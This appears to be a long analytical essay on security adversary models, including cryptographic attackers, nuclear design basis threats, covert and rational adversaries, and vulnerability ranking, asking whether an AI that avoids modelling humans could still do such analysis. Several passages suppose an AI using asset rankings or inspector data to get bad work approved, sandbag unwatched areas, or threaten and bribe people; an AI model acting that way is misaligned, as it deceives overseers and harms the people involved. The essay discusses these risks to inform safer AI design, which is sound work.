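A company that uses worst-case analysis puts its guard at the gate. It would do the same if it imagined an intruder who wants to maximize its loss. A real thief who cares only about cash isn't trying to do that. If the company knew that such a thief was coming, it would put the guard at the vault and lose 10 instead of 50.

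The attacker's knowledge also supports the view that the model resembles a mind. Dennett recommended first assuming that an agent knows every relevant fact its experience has made available and draws every conclusion that follows, then lowering these expectations as necessary. The Dolev-Yao attacker is close to this ideal starting point because it remembers every message it sees and can derive everything its rules allow. In a reachability game, the disturbance also responds to the controller from moment to moment, as an attentive opponent would.

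But we can describe any minimum as an enemy's choice. A boat that needs 1.5 metres of water can travel the length of a canal whose shallowest point is deeper than that. Imagining an enemy who always chooses the shallowest point would add nothing to the depth measurements. The zero-sum description specifies what an opponent would have to want to choose the worst case, but it gives no reason to think that any opponent wants it. By Dennett's standard, the desires it describes are therefore like the lectern's.

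The description becomes a claim about motive when the defender relies on it as a prediction. With the guard at the gate, the company loses at most 50 whatever the intruder wants. If the guard is at the vault instead, the company would lose 60 to an arsonist, so it is relying on the intruder being a thief. Any plan that includes an imagined opponent depends on such a prediction if the defender could do worse than planned when the opponent makes a different permitted choice.

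### The adversary as a way of reading "every"

Logicians use imaginary opponents to explain statements that have nothing to do with conflict. In dialogical logic, which Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz began to develop in the 1950s, a proponent defends a claim against an opponent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* explains that words such as "every" and "or" get their meaning from how the players can attack and defend claims that contain them. Jaakko Hintikka's game-theoretical semantics also treats a logical formula as a game between two players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and games* notes that logicians use such games to define truth.

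An opponent can be just a way of explaining the word "every". Take the claim that for every whole number there is a larger one. The opponent names a number, say 1,000, and the proponent answers with 1,001. The claim is true because the proponent can answer any number this way. The order of moves matters, as it does between the control and the disturbance in a reachability game. If the proponent had to name a number first, the opponent could always name a larger one, so no number is larger than all the others. None of this arithmetic depends on anyone wanting to win an argument.

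A security proof can be read in the same way. "No permitted run reveals the secret" means that an imaginary opponent who may pick any permitted run will never find one that reveals it. For secure encryption, the opponent names an efficient algorithm A and a power c, the defender answers with a key length N, and the opponent then names a key length n of at least N. The defender wins if A's advantage at that length is below 1/nᶜ. The polynomial-time adversary in this game is A, which is one of the opponent's moves, like the numbers c and n, rather than a player.

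Something may have a mind even if it can be described without one. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict everything a stockbroker did from physics alone. They would still miss something real if they didn't see that many different movements of fingers and vocal cords would have placed the same order for shares. The stockbroker's beliefs and desires explain what these movements have in common.

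This argument works for the stockbroker because his behaviour has a pattern. The permitted behaviour of a Dolev-Yao attacker has no such pattern, because it includes pointless sequences of messages as well as cunning ones. A pattern appears only once an analyst selects the runs that break the protocol, and a secure protocol has no such runs. The "every" reading therefore better describes the range of behaviour in all three models. It is a less complete description of a worst case that the software has computed, because that behaviour serves a goal.

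### Covering minds and representing one

A model that covers everything a human attacker could do doesn't necessarily represent that attacker. Even a model said to cover every strategy covers only those made up of permitted actions, which leaves out some things people do. For instance, the Dolev-Yao attacker can't telephone Alice and talk her into reading out her private key.

A list of all million six-digit codes includes the code of everyone who uses one, but it gives no information about what people chose, because the list would be the same if they chose at random. Suppose 20% of people use a date of birth (an invented figure). A century contains about 36,500 dates, so a thief who tries only those dates opens at least 20% of the locks, while the same number of random guesses opens less than 4%. Unlike the full list, the list of dates represents human behaviour, which is why it is useful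 despite covering fewer codes.

The definition of a polynomial-time adversary may cover minds. If a computer could efficiently simulate a human brain, that simulation would be one of the algorithms in the definition, and a proof about every efficient algorithm would apply to it. Like Rogaway's black-box theorems, the proof wouldn't contain a description of the brain, and an analyst could check it without running any attacker. The proof therefore doesn't raise the worry that an AI might create and delete simulated people.

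If the prover in a proof of knowledge were a simulated person, running the knowledge extractor would involve simulating that person, but proving a theorem about the extractor would not.

### Results by definition

The last test concerns manipulation. Dennett observed that people can design better traps for an animal by thinking about what it knows, prefers and wants to avoid. Manipulating a person takes the same kind of information, which the rules of the Dolev-Yao model don't contain. An AI that had learned only those rules couldn't predict which email a tired clerk is likely to open.

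| Test | Dolev-Yao attacker | Polynomial-time adversary | Worst-case disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's intentional stance | No, because every permitted message remains possible | No, because every efficient algorithm remains possible | No for the range. It predicts the worst case, but the design stance does so equally well |
| Belief and desire | No, because it has information but no desires | No, because the definition includes neither | No, because it can't be mistaken and its only "desire" is the minimum |
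| Teleological stance | It has a goal, but need not act efficiently | It has a goal, but need not act efficiently | The worst case is goal-directed, without mental states |
| Inverse planning | No, because its actions have no probabilities | No, because its choice of algorithm has no probability | No, because its actions have no probabilities |
| Orseau and colleagues | Doesn't apply to the range. Lowe's attack looks like an agent's | Depends on the algorithm | Doesn't apply to the range. The worst-case wind is borderline |
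| Kenton and colleagues | Only together with a search for attacks | Depends on the algorithm. A stored collision fails | Only together with the calculation |
| MacDermott and colleagues | The range has no score | No score until someone chooses an algorithm | The range has no score. The worst-case wind has the maximum |
| Information useful for manipulation | None | None | None in physical limits, a little in limits based on conduct |

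Under the definitions that require beliefs, desires or predicted choices, therefore, none of the three adversaries counts as a model of a mind when modelled by capability alone. Some worst cases do count under the definitions that require only a goal, most clearly the disturbance. For manipulation, the answer depends on where the numbers came from. If a braking limit of 8 m/s² comes from the behaviour of ordinary drivers, an AI could learn something from it about what other drivers expect and exploit that by braking harder. Such a limit is therefore a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's broad sense.

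Having a goal is also a poor guide to whether a model poses the danger the ban is meant to prevent. A table of which reports inspectors tend to approve has no goal, but an AI could use it to get bad work approved. A ban on representing anything goal-directed might still allow that table, while it would rule out a worst-case wind, which has a goal in the weak sense but is useless for manipulating anyone.

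A designer worried about manipulation should therefore check a model for information about people, and one worried about simulated persons should check what the AI runs. Yudkowsky's worry about a hostile superintelligence requires a further check of whether the AI follows the superintelligence's reasoning in detail, because the danger comes from doing so. A proof that covers every efficient algorithm also covers such an attacker, as long as the attacker is limited to polynomial time and the permitted actions, and the AI can complete the proof without working out anything the attacker would think.

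## Does choosing the attacker's powers and the losses to prevent bring motives back in?

Before an analysis begins, someone has to decide what the attacker can do and which losses the defence should prevent. The Dolev-Yao rules and the equations for reachable sets take both decisions as given. If the person who made them relied on a view of what attackers want, the result depends on that view, even though motives don't appear in the calculation.

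### Grounds for limiting an attacker

Every adversary model limits the attacker, because nothing is secure against someone who can do anything. Analysts justify these limits in several ways, only some of which require assumptions about what attackers want.

| Ground | Example of a limit | Does it need a view of what attackers want? |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | A car can brake at no more than 10 m/s² | No |
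| Mathematics | Nobody can decrypt a message without the key | No |
| Access | The attacker can read messages on the network but can't alter them | Not if the limit comes from the system's design. Yes if it depends on which insiders would help |
| Budget | The attacker can test at most 2⁸⁰ keys | Not if this is the most anyone could afford. Yes if it is the most anyone would choose to spend |
| Expected conduct | The attacker won't risk detection | Yes |

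Lowe's attacker was an ordinary user of the network, and an analyst can justify assuming that power by checking who can open an account. Access is harder to judge when it depends on employees. If three clerks have keys to a strongroom, an analyst can assume that any of them might help a thief. Ruling out the clerk who has worked there for thirty years requires a judgement about her loyalty.

Setting the attacker's budget can also involve assuming a motive. Suppose a safe holds £5,000 in cash and opening it takes £20,000 worth of equipment. An analyst who ignores this attack because it would lose money has assumed that the thief wants the cash. A business rival who wants to read a contract in the same safe might be willing to pay for the equipment.

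An analyst can avoid such assumptions by using only physical and mathematical limits on the attacker's powers. Cryptographers can often do this, because a key too long for any computer to guess adds very little work for its user. But no fence will stop an army, so anyone who protects a building has to plan for a smaller force and needs a reason for choosing its size.

### The design basis threat

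For American nuclear sites, this choice takes the form of a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had one in its regulations since 1979. The current version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*, describes saboteurs with military training, silenced automatic weapons, explosives, and vehicles for land and water. They may attack in several groups through several entrances, with help from an insider who disables the alarms. Sites must also prepare for bombs in vehicles and boats and for cyberattacks. The NRC does not publish the specific details, according to its *Design Basis Threat* (2005).

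Most of this is a list of powers, but the attackers are also "dedicated" and "willing to kill or be killed". The NRC added the second phrase in its 2007 final rule to cover suicide attacks, as World Nuclear News reported in *NRC updates terrorism regulations*. The phrase describes a state of mind, but it works as a power in the analysis because it allows plans with no escape route. A defender who prepares only for attackers with an escape route assumes that they want to survive, so adding the phrase makes the list depend less on attackers' motives.

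The International Atomic Energy Agency explains how states should draw up such lists in *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021). Officials first gather intelligence on possible adversaries' numbers, weapons and skills, and also on their motivation, persistence and willingness to risk their lives. They then drop any adversary that could not cause unacceptable radiological consequences. Next, they may drop those that could but seem to have neither the motivation nor the intention. They sort the rest into types, adjust the types for policy reasons and tailor them to particular sites.

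Suppose the intelligence describes twelve militants with explosives who want to sabotage a reactor, twenty smugglers with automatic weapons who care only about moving drugs, and a protester with bolt cutters. Officials drop the protester for lack of capability and the smugglers for lack of motive, so the site prepares for twelve attackers. Engineers can then test its fences and guards without asking what those attackers want, and the result holds for any twelve people with the same equipment and skills. But if someone pays the smugglers to attack the reactor, the site faces a larger force than the engineers tested for.

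The IAEA urges caution about dropping a highly capable adversary only because it seems to lack a motive. It asks officials to consider whether their information is good enough to support the decision, to record their reasons, and to reconsider if they learn something new. It also recommends considering a design basis threat for a lower-risk site if there is a highly capable group with unknown intentions.

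Officials could leave out the motive test and plan for twenty attackers with both automatic weapons and explosives. But the IAEA advises against combining the most extreme attributes of different adversaries, and wants a combination that could realistically occur together. Among its policy adjustments, allowing for uncertainty tends to raise the powers that officials assume, while weighing costs against benefits may lower them. Above some level of attacker capability, the state takes over the main responsibility for defence from the site's operator, partly because the operator may not have the resources. Officials could set a limit based only on what a defender can afford without considering motives, but that limit would give them no reason to expect attackers to stay below it.

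The IAEA's descriptions of the design basis threat differ. Its web page *Design Basis Threat (DBT)* mentions only adversaries' capabilities, while the 2021 guide also mentions their intentions. Both make sense, because a finished design basis threat mostly lists capabilities, but officials consider motives when deciding which capabilities to include.

A mind-blind AI could work from the finished document. The IAEA's model version is a form with entries such as the number of attackers, their weapons, and whether they are willing to die. The AI could test a site plan against the completed form. The guide asks operators to identify likely routes into the site, but the AI could check every route. It couldn't decide whether to exclude the smugglers from the document, so officials would have to decide that and revise the decision as their intelligence changed.

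### Cheats who fear detection

Some cryptographers take attackers' preferences into account, because protection against an attacker who fears getting caught can be more efficient. Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced such a "covert adversary" at a conference in 2007 and gave a fuller account in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2010). They studied secure computation, in which several parties calculate a result from their private data without revealing the data to one another. Two companies might use it to find out which made the higher bid.

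Researchers had mostly considered two kinds of adversary for this task. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn extra information from the messages it receives, while a malicious one may do anything. Protocols that resist only semi-honest adversaries are fast but give weak guarantees, and those that resist malicious ones were usually too slow to use. Aumann and Lindell thought that many real companies and politicians fall between the two, because they would cheat if they could get away with it but wouldn't risk the embarrassment of being caught.

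One way to formalise this would be to consider only adversaries whose messages look honest. Aumann and Lindell rejected this definition for several reasons. If two parties toss a coin over a network, a cheat could make one result twice as likely as the other without any single toss proving it. An adversary might also accept a one-in-a-million risk of detection, and the definition would then offer no protection.

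Their definition instead covers every polynomial-time adversary and makes the protocol responsible for detecting cheats. If an adversary's strategy would succeed in cheating with probability p, then

P(honest parties detect the cheating) ≥ ε × p

where ε is a number between 0 and 1 called the deterrence factor. The probability of detection has to depend on p because nobody can catch an adversary in more than 1% of runs if it cheats in only 1% of them.

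Aumann and Lindell stressed that they assume nothing about whether the adversary minds being caught. The inequality is therefore a capability-only result, and it stays the same whatever the adversary wants. Motives matter only when someone uses it to predict that an adversary won't cheat. Suppose a cheat would gain G from the other party's secrets and lose L if caught. In the strongest version of the definition, a cheat who is caught learns nothing, so cheating pays on average only if

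(1 − ε)G > εL

If ε is 1/2, any loss greater than G deters the cheat. If ε is 9/10, a loss greater than a ninth of G is enough. In a weaker version, the cheat keeps the secrets even when caught, so at ε = 1/2 the loss has to be more than twice G. Aumann and Lindell compared this to letting captured bank robbers keep the money.

This approach made the computation much cheaper. In a standard method for two parties, one sends the other an encrypted version of the calculation to run. A dishonest sender could encrypt a different calculation, perhaps one that reveals the other party's data. Aumann and Lindell therefore have the sender prepare ℓ versions, and the receiver opens all but one to check them. If one of three versions is bad and the receiver chooses at random, there is a two-thirds chance of finding it. Another safeguard splits each bit of input into m random parts. Together, the two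 give

ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2¹⁻ᵐ)

When ℓ and m are both 3, ε is 1/2, and when both are 10, it is about 9/10. The amount of data the parties exchange grows in proportion to ℓ. The corresponding factor had to be at least 680 in one of the best general protocols against malicious adversaries at the time, although researchers conjectured that 160 would be enough.

*From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost* (Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen, 2009) shows how to convert a protocol for semi-honest adversaries into one that catches cheating with probability 1/4, provided that most of the parties are honest. The converted protocol uses roughly twice the resources of the original, plus an amount that depends only on the number of inputs.

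Whether detection deters anyone also depends on who learns of it. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) notes that an honest party in the original model can't prove to outsiders that the other party cheated, which rules out many practical uses. Gilad Asharov and Claudio Orlandi addressed this in 2012 by letting the honest party produce evidence that anyone can check. In the calculation above, such evidence would raise L for a company that cares about its reputation with customers, but might not for one that is about to close down.

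### Attackers with something to gain

Other models include the attacker's preferences in the definition. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* describes participants who depart from the protocol if and only if doing so is in their best interest, and suggests that such behaviour may be easier to handle than malicious behaviour. Juan Garay and colleagues took a related approach in 2013 with rational protocol design. The participants are honest, but an outside attacker can take control of some of them and does so only if it has an incentive.

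In a simplified version of this idea, the attacker gains v by breaking the protocol and pays c for each participant it controls. If it controls t participants and then succeeds with probability q, its expected profit is

qv − ct

Suppose a protocol has ten participants and fails once the attacker controls six. If each costs £20,000 to control, a successful attack costs £120,000. An attacker who would gain £100,000 has no reason to attempt it, so the protocol counts as secure. If the gain is £150,000, the same protocol counts as insecure. This model is therefore not capability-only, because whether the protocol counts as secure depends on what the attacker stands to gain.

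In return, some tasks that are impossible against a worst-case adversary become possible. Groce, Katz and colleagues, in *Byzantine Agreement with a Rational Adversary*, considered a group that must settle on a single value even though an adversary controls some of its members. This is known to be impossible if the adversary controls at least half of them, but they showed that the impossibility no longer holds for a rational adversary with certain natural preferences. Badertscher, Garay and colleagues, in *But Why Does It Work?*, applied rational protocol design to Bitcoin, which earlier work had found secure only if honest participants held most of the computing power.

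A mistake about motives does more damage in a rational model than in a covert one. If a company doesn't care about its reputation, it may cheat in Aumann and Lindell's protocol and learn the secret, but it still faces the stated chance of detection. If the attacker in the ten-participant example values success at £150,000 but the designer assumed £100,000, the rational model no longer guarantees anything.

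A mind-blind AI could calculate with either model if its operators supplied the numbers, but those numbers would still be information about someone. Knowing the cost c of breaking into a computer would not help an AI manipulate people, but if c were the price at which an employee would accept a bribe, the AI would know exactly how much to offer.

### Starting from the software or from the attacker

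Engineers who design ordinary software also have to decide which attacks to consider, a task called threat modelling, but they rarely have intelligence reports to work from. They are often advised to "think like an attacker". Adam Shostack, a security engineer who used to work at Microsoft, has argued against this advice for years. In *Think Like An Attacker?*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he wrote that most people don't know how attackers spend their days or what matters to them. He compared the advice to telling people to think like a professional chef when most of them don't know how to cook a hundred dinners in an hour. He recommended starting with the software's design instead, because engineers do know that.

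Shostack added in *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake* that even specialists misjudge how other people think. He cited President Obama's remark that tribal division in Libya was greater than American analysts had expected, although they had enormous resources and Libyan society wasn't trying to hide anything. Shostack doubted that software developers would do better at understanding a secretive group of hackers. He still thought that defenders should pay attention to what real attackers do.

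For a book on threat modelling, Shostack had also catalogued every serious grouping of attackers he could find. An article about children getting round the time limits on their iPhones made him realise that they all left out children. As he explained in *Who Are We Kidding with Attacker-Centered Threat Modeling?*, they also left out other family members, including estranged and former partners, who are especially hard to protect against. An engineer who starts from a phone's design might not think of a jealous husband either, but would ask what someone holding the unlocked phone can do, and the answer is the same for a husband, a child or a thief.

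The appendix of that book, *Threat Modeling* (2014), reproduces several of the lists. One from 1988 has four characters, including a 19-year-old addict who steals to pay for drugs and a "gentleman criminal" who steals art. Intel's list has 22 types of attacker. The most detailed list comes from Dave Aucsmith and two colleagues at Microsoft, who analysed FBI data on cyberattacks between 1999 and 2003. They sorted attackers by skill and by four motives (curiosity, fame, personal gain and national interest), and described eight typical people. One is a first-year student who runs attacks meant for Windows against Linux computers, and another has attacked her local library's computers over a 25-cent late fine.

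These profiles make threats seem real, and the better ones draw on evidence about past attacks. Shostack thought that a list Verizon compiled from its security breach data was best suited to protecting systems already in operation. But he warned that many projects had failed because attacker profiles are hard to create. A label such as "terrorist" also doesn't specify the attacker's powers, since a terrorist might have a government laboratory's help. Shostack suggested that teams might have more success if they researched attackers, including by interviewing some, as carefully as good product designers research customers.

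John Kelsey, who had worked as a security consultant, defended the advice in a comment on Shostack's first post. He wrote that designers usually like their systems and look for reasons why attacks are impossible. He had often found serious problems by repeatedly asking a designer why a particular attack wouldn't work. The designer often had all the information needed to find the attack but hadn't been looking for one. Kelsey also wanted designers to learn what tools and resources attackers are likely to have.

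Much of what Kelsey defended is compatible with a capability-only model. Asking why an attacker can't do something means looking for a run that violates the security property, and tools and resources are capabilities. He also thought there was an attacker's mindset that might be more of a talent than a skill, but he described it as a person's enjoyment of breaking things, which doesn't require a theory of what any particular attacker wants. Motives help more with predicting which attacks will come first. Shostack's starting point is better for a mind-blind AI, because the AI is allowed to study the software's design in full.

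### What a statement of losses reveals

A security property states what someone wants to protect, so an AI that receives one learns something about people. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that an AI learns something about people even from an abstract puzzle.

Some critics of the ban on human models even argue that almost every concept people use is implicitly human, except perhaps those of quantum field theory. For example, engineers who want an AI to avoid side effects have to decide which differences between two states of the world count, and they usually decide by what people care about. Supporters of the ban reply that its purpose is to avoid particular hazards, such as manipulation, not to remove every human trace. If a definition of "human-independent" allowed only fundamental physics, they would look for a better one. The critics still worry that designers who push hard to reduce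 human modelling may end up with AIs that do some of it anyway, in ways that are harder to see.

Whether choosing the losses to prevent brings motives back in depends on the security property. Almost everyone who uses a secret key wants it to stay secret. The property "key k stays secret" would be the same for a bank, a hospital or a smuggler, so an AI that reads it learns very little about the person who wrote it. It learns that somebody has a secret, but not what the secret is for or what they would give up to keep it.

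A ranked list of assets is different, because each organisation's list reflects its own priorities. Suppose a hospital ranks ten assets, with patient records first, the director's emails second and the payroll system sixth. If all 3,628,800 possible orders seemed equally likely beforehand, the list gives about 22 bits of information about what the hospital's managers value, as much as the answers to 22 well-chosen yes-or-no questions. A technical description of a cipher may contain far more information, but none of it is about people.

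An AI could misuse the hospital's list in at least two of the ways that worried Kumar and Garrabrant. The director's emails rank high on the list, which suggests that a threat to publish them would be effective. The list also helps the AI predict where inspectors will look hardest, so it could do careful work on the patient records and poor work on the payroll system.

Operators can reduce this risk by giving the AI a separate security property for each asset, with meaningless labels and in random order. The AI reports which properties fail, and the operators decide which failures to fix first. This works as long as the AI has time to check every property. If it also has to plan how to divide limited protection among the assets, it will need their order of importance and often a numerical value for each.

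Labels don't help when the hard part is deciding what the property should be. Shostack gave the example of a phone whose call history includes calls to a domestic violence hotline. The owner may need to delete these calls, because a violent partner's finding them can lead to further abuse. Visible signs of deletion might also be dangerous, since people who work with victims told him that abuse can follow when someone appears to be hiding their browsing. But a parent who checks a young child's calls may want a history that the child can't edit. The software and the phone holder's powers can be the same in both cases, yet the two families need opposite security properties. A mind-blind AI could check either property once someone had written it down, but it would need to understand the people involved to know which one to check.

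## Can threats be ranked without modelling motives?

A thorough security analysis usually finds more possible attacks than anyone can prevent. Tens of thousands of vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker could use, are published every year. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, cite one study in which companies fixed about 16% of their vulnerabilities a month, and another that found evidence of attackers using only about 5%. The companies could keep up if they knew which 5% to fix. Éireann Leverett, who forecasts vulnerability numbers for FIRST, an association of security teams, said in comments reported by SecurityBrief that the challenge is now to verify, coordinate and prioritise flaws rather than to find them.

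A mind-blind AI that searched for attacks would add to this list, so its operators would need a way to rank the results. They could use the worst loss each attack could cause, the resources it would require, how often attackers have done similar things, or what attackers want.

### Ranking by loss and by cost

To rank attacks by worst loss, an AI needs to know what people would lose, so it learns something about those people, as it does from the hospital's list of assets. For software flaws, a common substitute for this ranking is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. The rating reflects how hard a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it allows, but not whether anyone is exploiting it. The SANS Internet Storm Center points out that a flaw rated 9.8 in obscure software is less dangerous in practice than one rated 6.5 that criminals are using in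 ransomware attacks.

Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* measures how well severity alone identifies the vulnerabilities that attackers will use. About half of roughly 239,000 rated vulnerabilities have a severity score of 7 or higher. A company that fixed all of these would have addressed about 75% of the vulnerabilities that attackers used in the next 30 days, but only about 6% of its fixes would have been for those vulnerabilities.

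Worst-case reasoning also produces many ties. Suppose ten flaws each give an attacker full control of the same server. Fixing nine of them leaves the worst loss unchanged, so the analysis gives no reason to fix any one of them first. An analyst can still look for a single change that blocks all ten, such as disconnecting the server from the internet. NIST's 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* likewise notes that redesigning how an organisation works is sometimes the most effective way to reduce risk.

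The attacker's costs can settle some of the remaining choices. Take three invented attacks that are equally expensive to prevent:

| Attack | Cost to the attacker | Loss to the defender |
|---|---|---|
| A | £500 | £90,000 |
| B | £5,000 | £40,000 |
| C | £50,000 | £400,000 |

Anyone who can afford B can also afford A, which does more damage. Preventing B first would leave the worst loss unchanged for every budget, so A should come before B whatever the attacker wants. Choosing between A and C is harder because C is the most damaging attack available to anyone with at least £50,000 to spend, but nobody else can afford it. A defender who puts A first because attackers prefer cheap attacks is using a simple motive model.

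That model is often reasonable. According to NIST, sophisticated attackers who meet a defence tend to look for the path of least resistance, though their responses are not always predictable and also depend on what they expect to gain. The resources attacks require may also not fit on a single scale, since one attack may take money and another an employee's key.

### One guard and two targets

A small example shows how much a defender can gain from knowing what an attacker wants, and how much they can lose by getting it wrong. A defender has one guard and two targets, and would lose 10 from a successful attack on target 1 and 4 from one on target 2. An attack on the guarded target fails. The attacker knows how often the guard is at each target, but not where the guard is today.

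If the guard is at target 1 with probability p, the defender's expected losses are

attack on target 1: 10(1 − p)

attack on target 2: 4p

Raising p reduces the first loss and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. They are equal when p is 5/7, and the expected loss is then 20/7, or about 2.86, whichever target the attacker chooses. This plan is also the best one in a zero-sum game, but it limits the expected loss to 2.86 whatever the attacker wants.

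Now suppose the defender knows that the attacker values target 1 at 2 and target 2 at 6. The attacker's expected gain is 2(1 − p) from target 1 and 6p from target 2. These are equal when p is 1/4, and the defender's expected loss is then 1 if the attacker chooses target 2. Game theorists usually assume that an indifferent attacker makes the choice that suits the defender. Even without this assumption, the defender can set p to 0.26, which makes the attacker prefer target 2, and lose only 1.04. Knowing the attacker's values has cut the expected loss by about 65%.

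The guard now spends only a quarter of the time at the target that matters most to the defender. If the belief about the attacker is wrong and the attacker wants target 1, the expected loss is 7.5.

| Probability that the guard is at target 1 | Loss if the attacker chooses target 1 | Loss if the attacker chooses target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 7.5 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 2 |
| 5/7 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

If the defender is right about the attacker's preference with probability c, and a mistake means an attack on target 1, then the plan based on motives has an expected loss of c + 7.5(1 − c). This is lower than 20/7 only if c is greater than 5/7, so the preference is worth acting on only if the defender is more than about 71% sure of it.

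### Predicting attacks from past attacks

Software defenders can often rank threats using records of past attacks instead of a theory about attackers. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST hosts, gives every published vulnerability a daily score, the estimated probability that someone will observe an attempt to exploit it within the next 30 days. Security companies supply records of attempts on their customers' systems, and a machine-learning model learns which features of a vulnerability tend to precede them. These features include whether an attacker can exploit the vulnerability remotely, whether it lets the attacker run code, and whether anyone has published a program that exploits it.

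The first version of EPSS had only 16 variables, so that it could run in a spreadsheet, while the third had about 1,500. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives 15 June 2026 as the release date of version 5, the current one. The company, which trains and runs the model, scores each version on how well it ranks vulnerabilities that attackers use above those they don't. A perfect model would score 1 and random guessing about 0.025. On the same data from May 2026, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514.

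*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) reported 0.779 for version 3 on a similar measure. Version 4 started to count more kinds of evidence of attacks, which changed what the model had to predict, so the newer versions' lower scores don't mean they are worse. All these figures come from people who develop the system.

Predicting attacks can greatly reduce the number of vulnerabilities that defenders need to fix. Empirical Security chose an EPSS threshold that covered roughly as many of the attacked vulnerabilities as fixing everything rated 7 or higher, while requiring fixes for only 6% of all vulnerabilities instead of 50.7%. About 47% of those fixes were for flaws that attackers went on to use. But the scores describe attacks across all the systems that the data suppliers watch, and a particular organisation may face different attacks. CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of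 software flaws, warned that EPSS version 2 was much narrower in its application than people might expect.

A score depends on the model as well as on attackers. On 15 June 2026, one vulnerability's score rose from 0.09% to 0.69%, according to cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5613* (2026). Version 5 of the model was due that day, so the new model is a more likely explanation than a sudden change in attackers' behaviour.

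EPSS looks only 30 days ahead, so Mell and Spring proposed a way to estimate whether attackers have already used a vulnerability. Their metric, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), combines the old scores e₁ to eₙ from successive 30-day periods:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

Each bracket is the chance that nobody observed an attack in one period, and the product is the chance that nobody observed one in any period. If the last period is incomplete, the formula reduces its score in proportion. One flaw in a WordPress plugin never scored above 16% in 20 periods, but its LEV was 70%.

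Adding up these probabilities gives an estimate of how many vulnerabilities attackers have ever used. Mell and Spring got 1.5% for vulnerabilities published since March 2023, 4.7% for those since February 2022 and 14.6% for all 273,979 in their data. Attackers have had longer to use older vulnerabilities, but the scores for these are also less reliable. Empirical Security found evidence of attacks on around 12,000 vulnerabilities every month, which is about 5% of the 239,000 with severity ratings. The share evidently depends a great deal on which vulnerabilities and what evidence someone counts.

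Mell and Spring acknowledged that the error in LEV is unknown, because nobody has published the data needed to test it. They also compared it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Even the full set of vulnerabilities with an LEV above 10% included no more than 60% of those on the list. Attackers are bound to use some low-probability vulnerabilities because there are so many of them.

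The formula uses "≥" because EPSS's developers deliberately left out information about past attacks on each vulnerability. When they tried including it, the model gave low scores to any vulnerability that nobody had yet seen attacked. Without it, a vulnerability's score doesn't rise after an attack. Mell and Spring argue that it should, and that EPSS scores are therefore too low for vulnerabilities that have already been attacked.

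"Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities" gives five reasons for treating the result of its LEV formula as a minimum. Three are that an attack shows attackers can make a working tool, they can reach the flaw in real systems, and defenders can detect the attempt. The other two concern what attackers want. Attackers wouldn't have used the flaw unless it was useful to them, and they have no reason to abandon a tool that works. The argument therefore relies partly on motives, although the formula doesn't include them.

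### How people choose a target

*Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) tested whether defenders do better when they model how human attackers choose. The main experiment was an online game based on Los Angeles International Airport, with three guards and eight terminals as targets. Each player saw the reward for attacking each target successfully, the penalty for failing and the probability that it was guarded, and then chose one target.

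Nguyen and colleagues compared two ways of placing the guards. MATCH, a robust method, assumes that the attacker will probably choose the best target but limits the damage from other choices. In its standard form, if the attacker scores 2 points less by choosing a worse target, the defender scores at most 2 points less than if the attacker had chosen the best one. Earlier experiments found that MATCH did better than a model in which people are more likely to choose targets with a higher expected value.

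The new method, SU-BRQR, used a different model of human choice. It assumes that the probability of an attack on a target is proportional to

exp(−9.85x + 0.37R + 0.15P)

where x is the probability that a guard is there, R is the attacker's reward and P is the penalty, a negative number. Nguyen and colleagues estimated these weights from only 33 people. Raising x by 10 percentage points makes a target about 63% less attractive relative to the others, and it would take about 2.7 extra points of reward to make up for this. The model's predictions fitted players' choices in 51% of a separate set of 100 games, compared with 8% for the older model.

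They then tested SU-BRQR and MATCH with 22 sets of rewards and penalties. The table shows how often one method had a statistically significant advantage.

| Players and game | SU-BRQR better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, original weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
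| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts, serving or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit, chose more rationally than the online workers but still far from perfectly. A method that assumed perfect rationality did worse than SU-BRQR against them in all 22 cases, significantly so in 19. SU-BRQR's lead over MATCH was smaller against the experts, whose choices had not been used to estimate its weights. Its lead was also smaller in the larger game until Nguyen and colleagues estimated new weights from that game. When they improved MATCH by giving it the same model of what people find attractive and tuning its limit on damage, SU-BRQR was ahead in only five cases and behind in three.

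A model of human choice was therefore useful, especially when it came from the same kind of people playing the same kind of game. But these results don't show how well a defender could do without modelling motives. Unlike the 5/7 plan, all the methods tested, including MATCH, use the attacker's rewards and penalties, which the experimenters had set and shown to the players. In the guard example, this would be like knowing that the attacker values the targets at 2 and 6, and asking only how reliably the attacker acts on those values. The difference between the methods in the 22 cases is also larger than is typical, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the cases partly so that the methods would place the guards differently.

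### Standards that rate intent

Some official guidance explicitly includes motive in the ranking. In the NIST guide, the likelihood of an attack typically depends on the adversary's intent, capability and targeting. For accidents, equipment failures and natural disasters, organisations use historical evidence and other data instead. They estimate how likely an event is to start and how likely it is then to cause harm, and combine the two. *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*, by Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart, describes a method from MITRE, an American research organisation, that rates adversaries by the same three characteristics.

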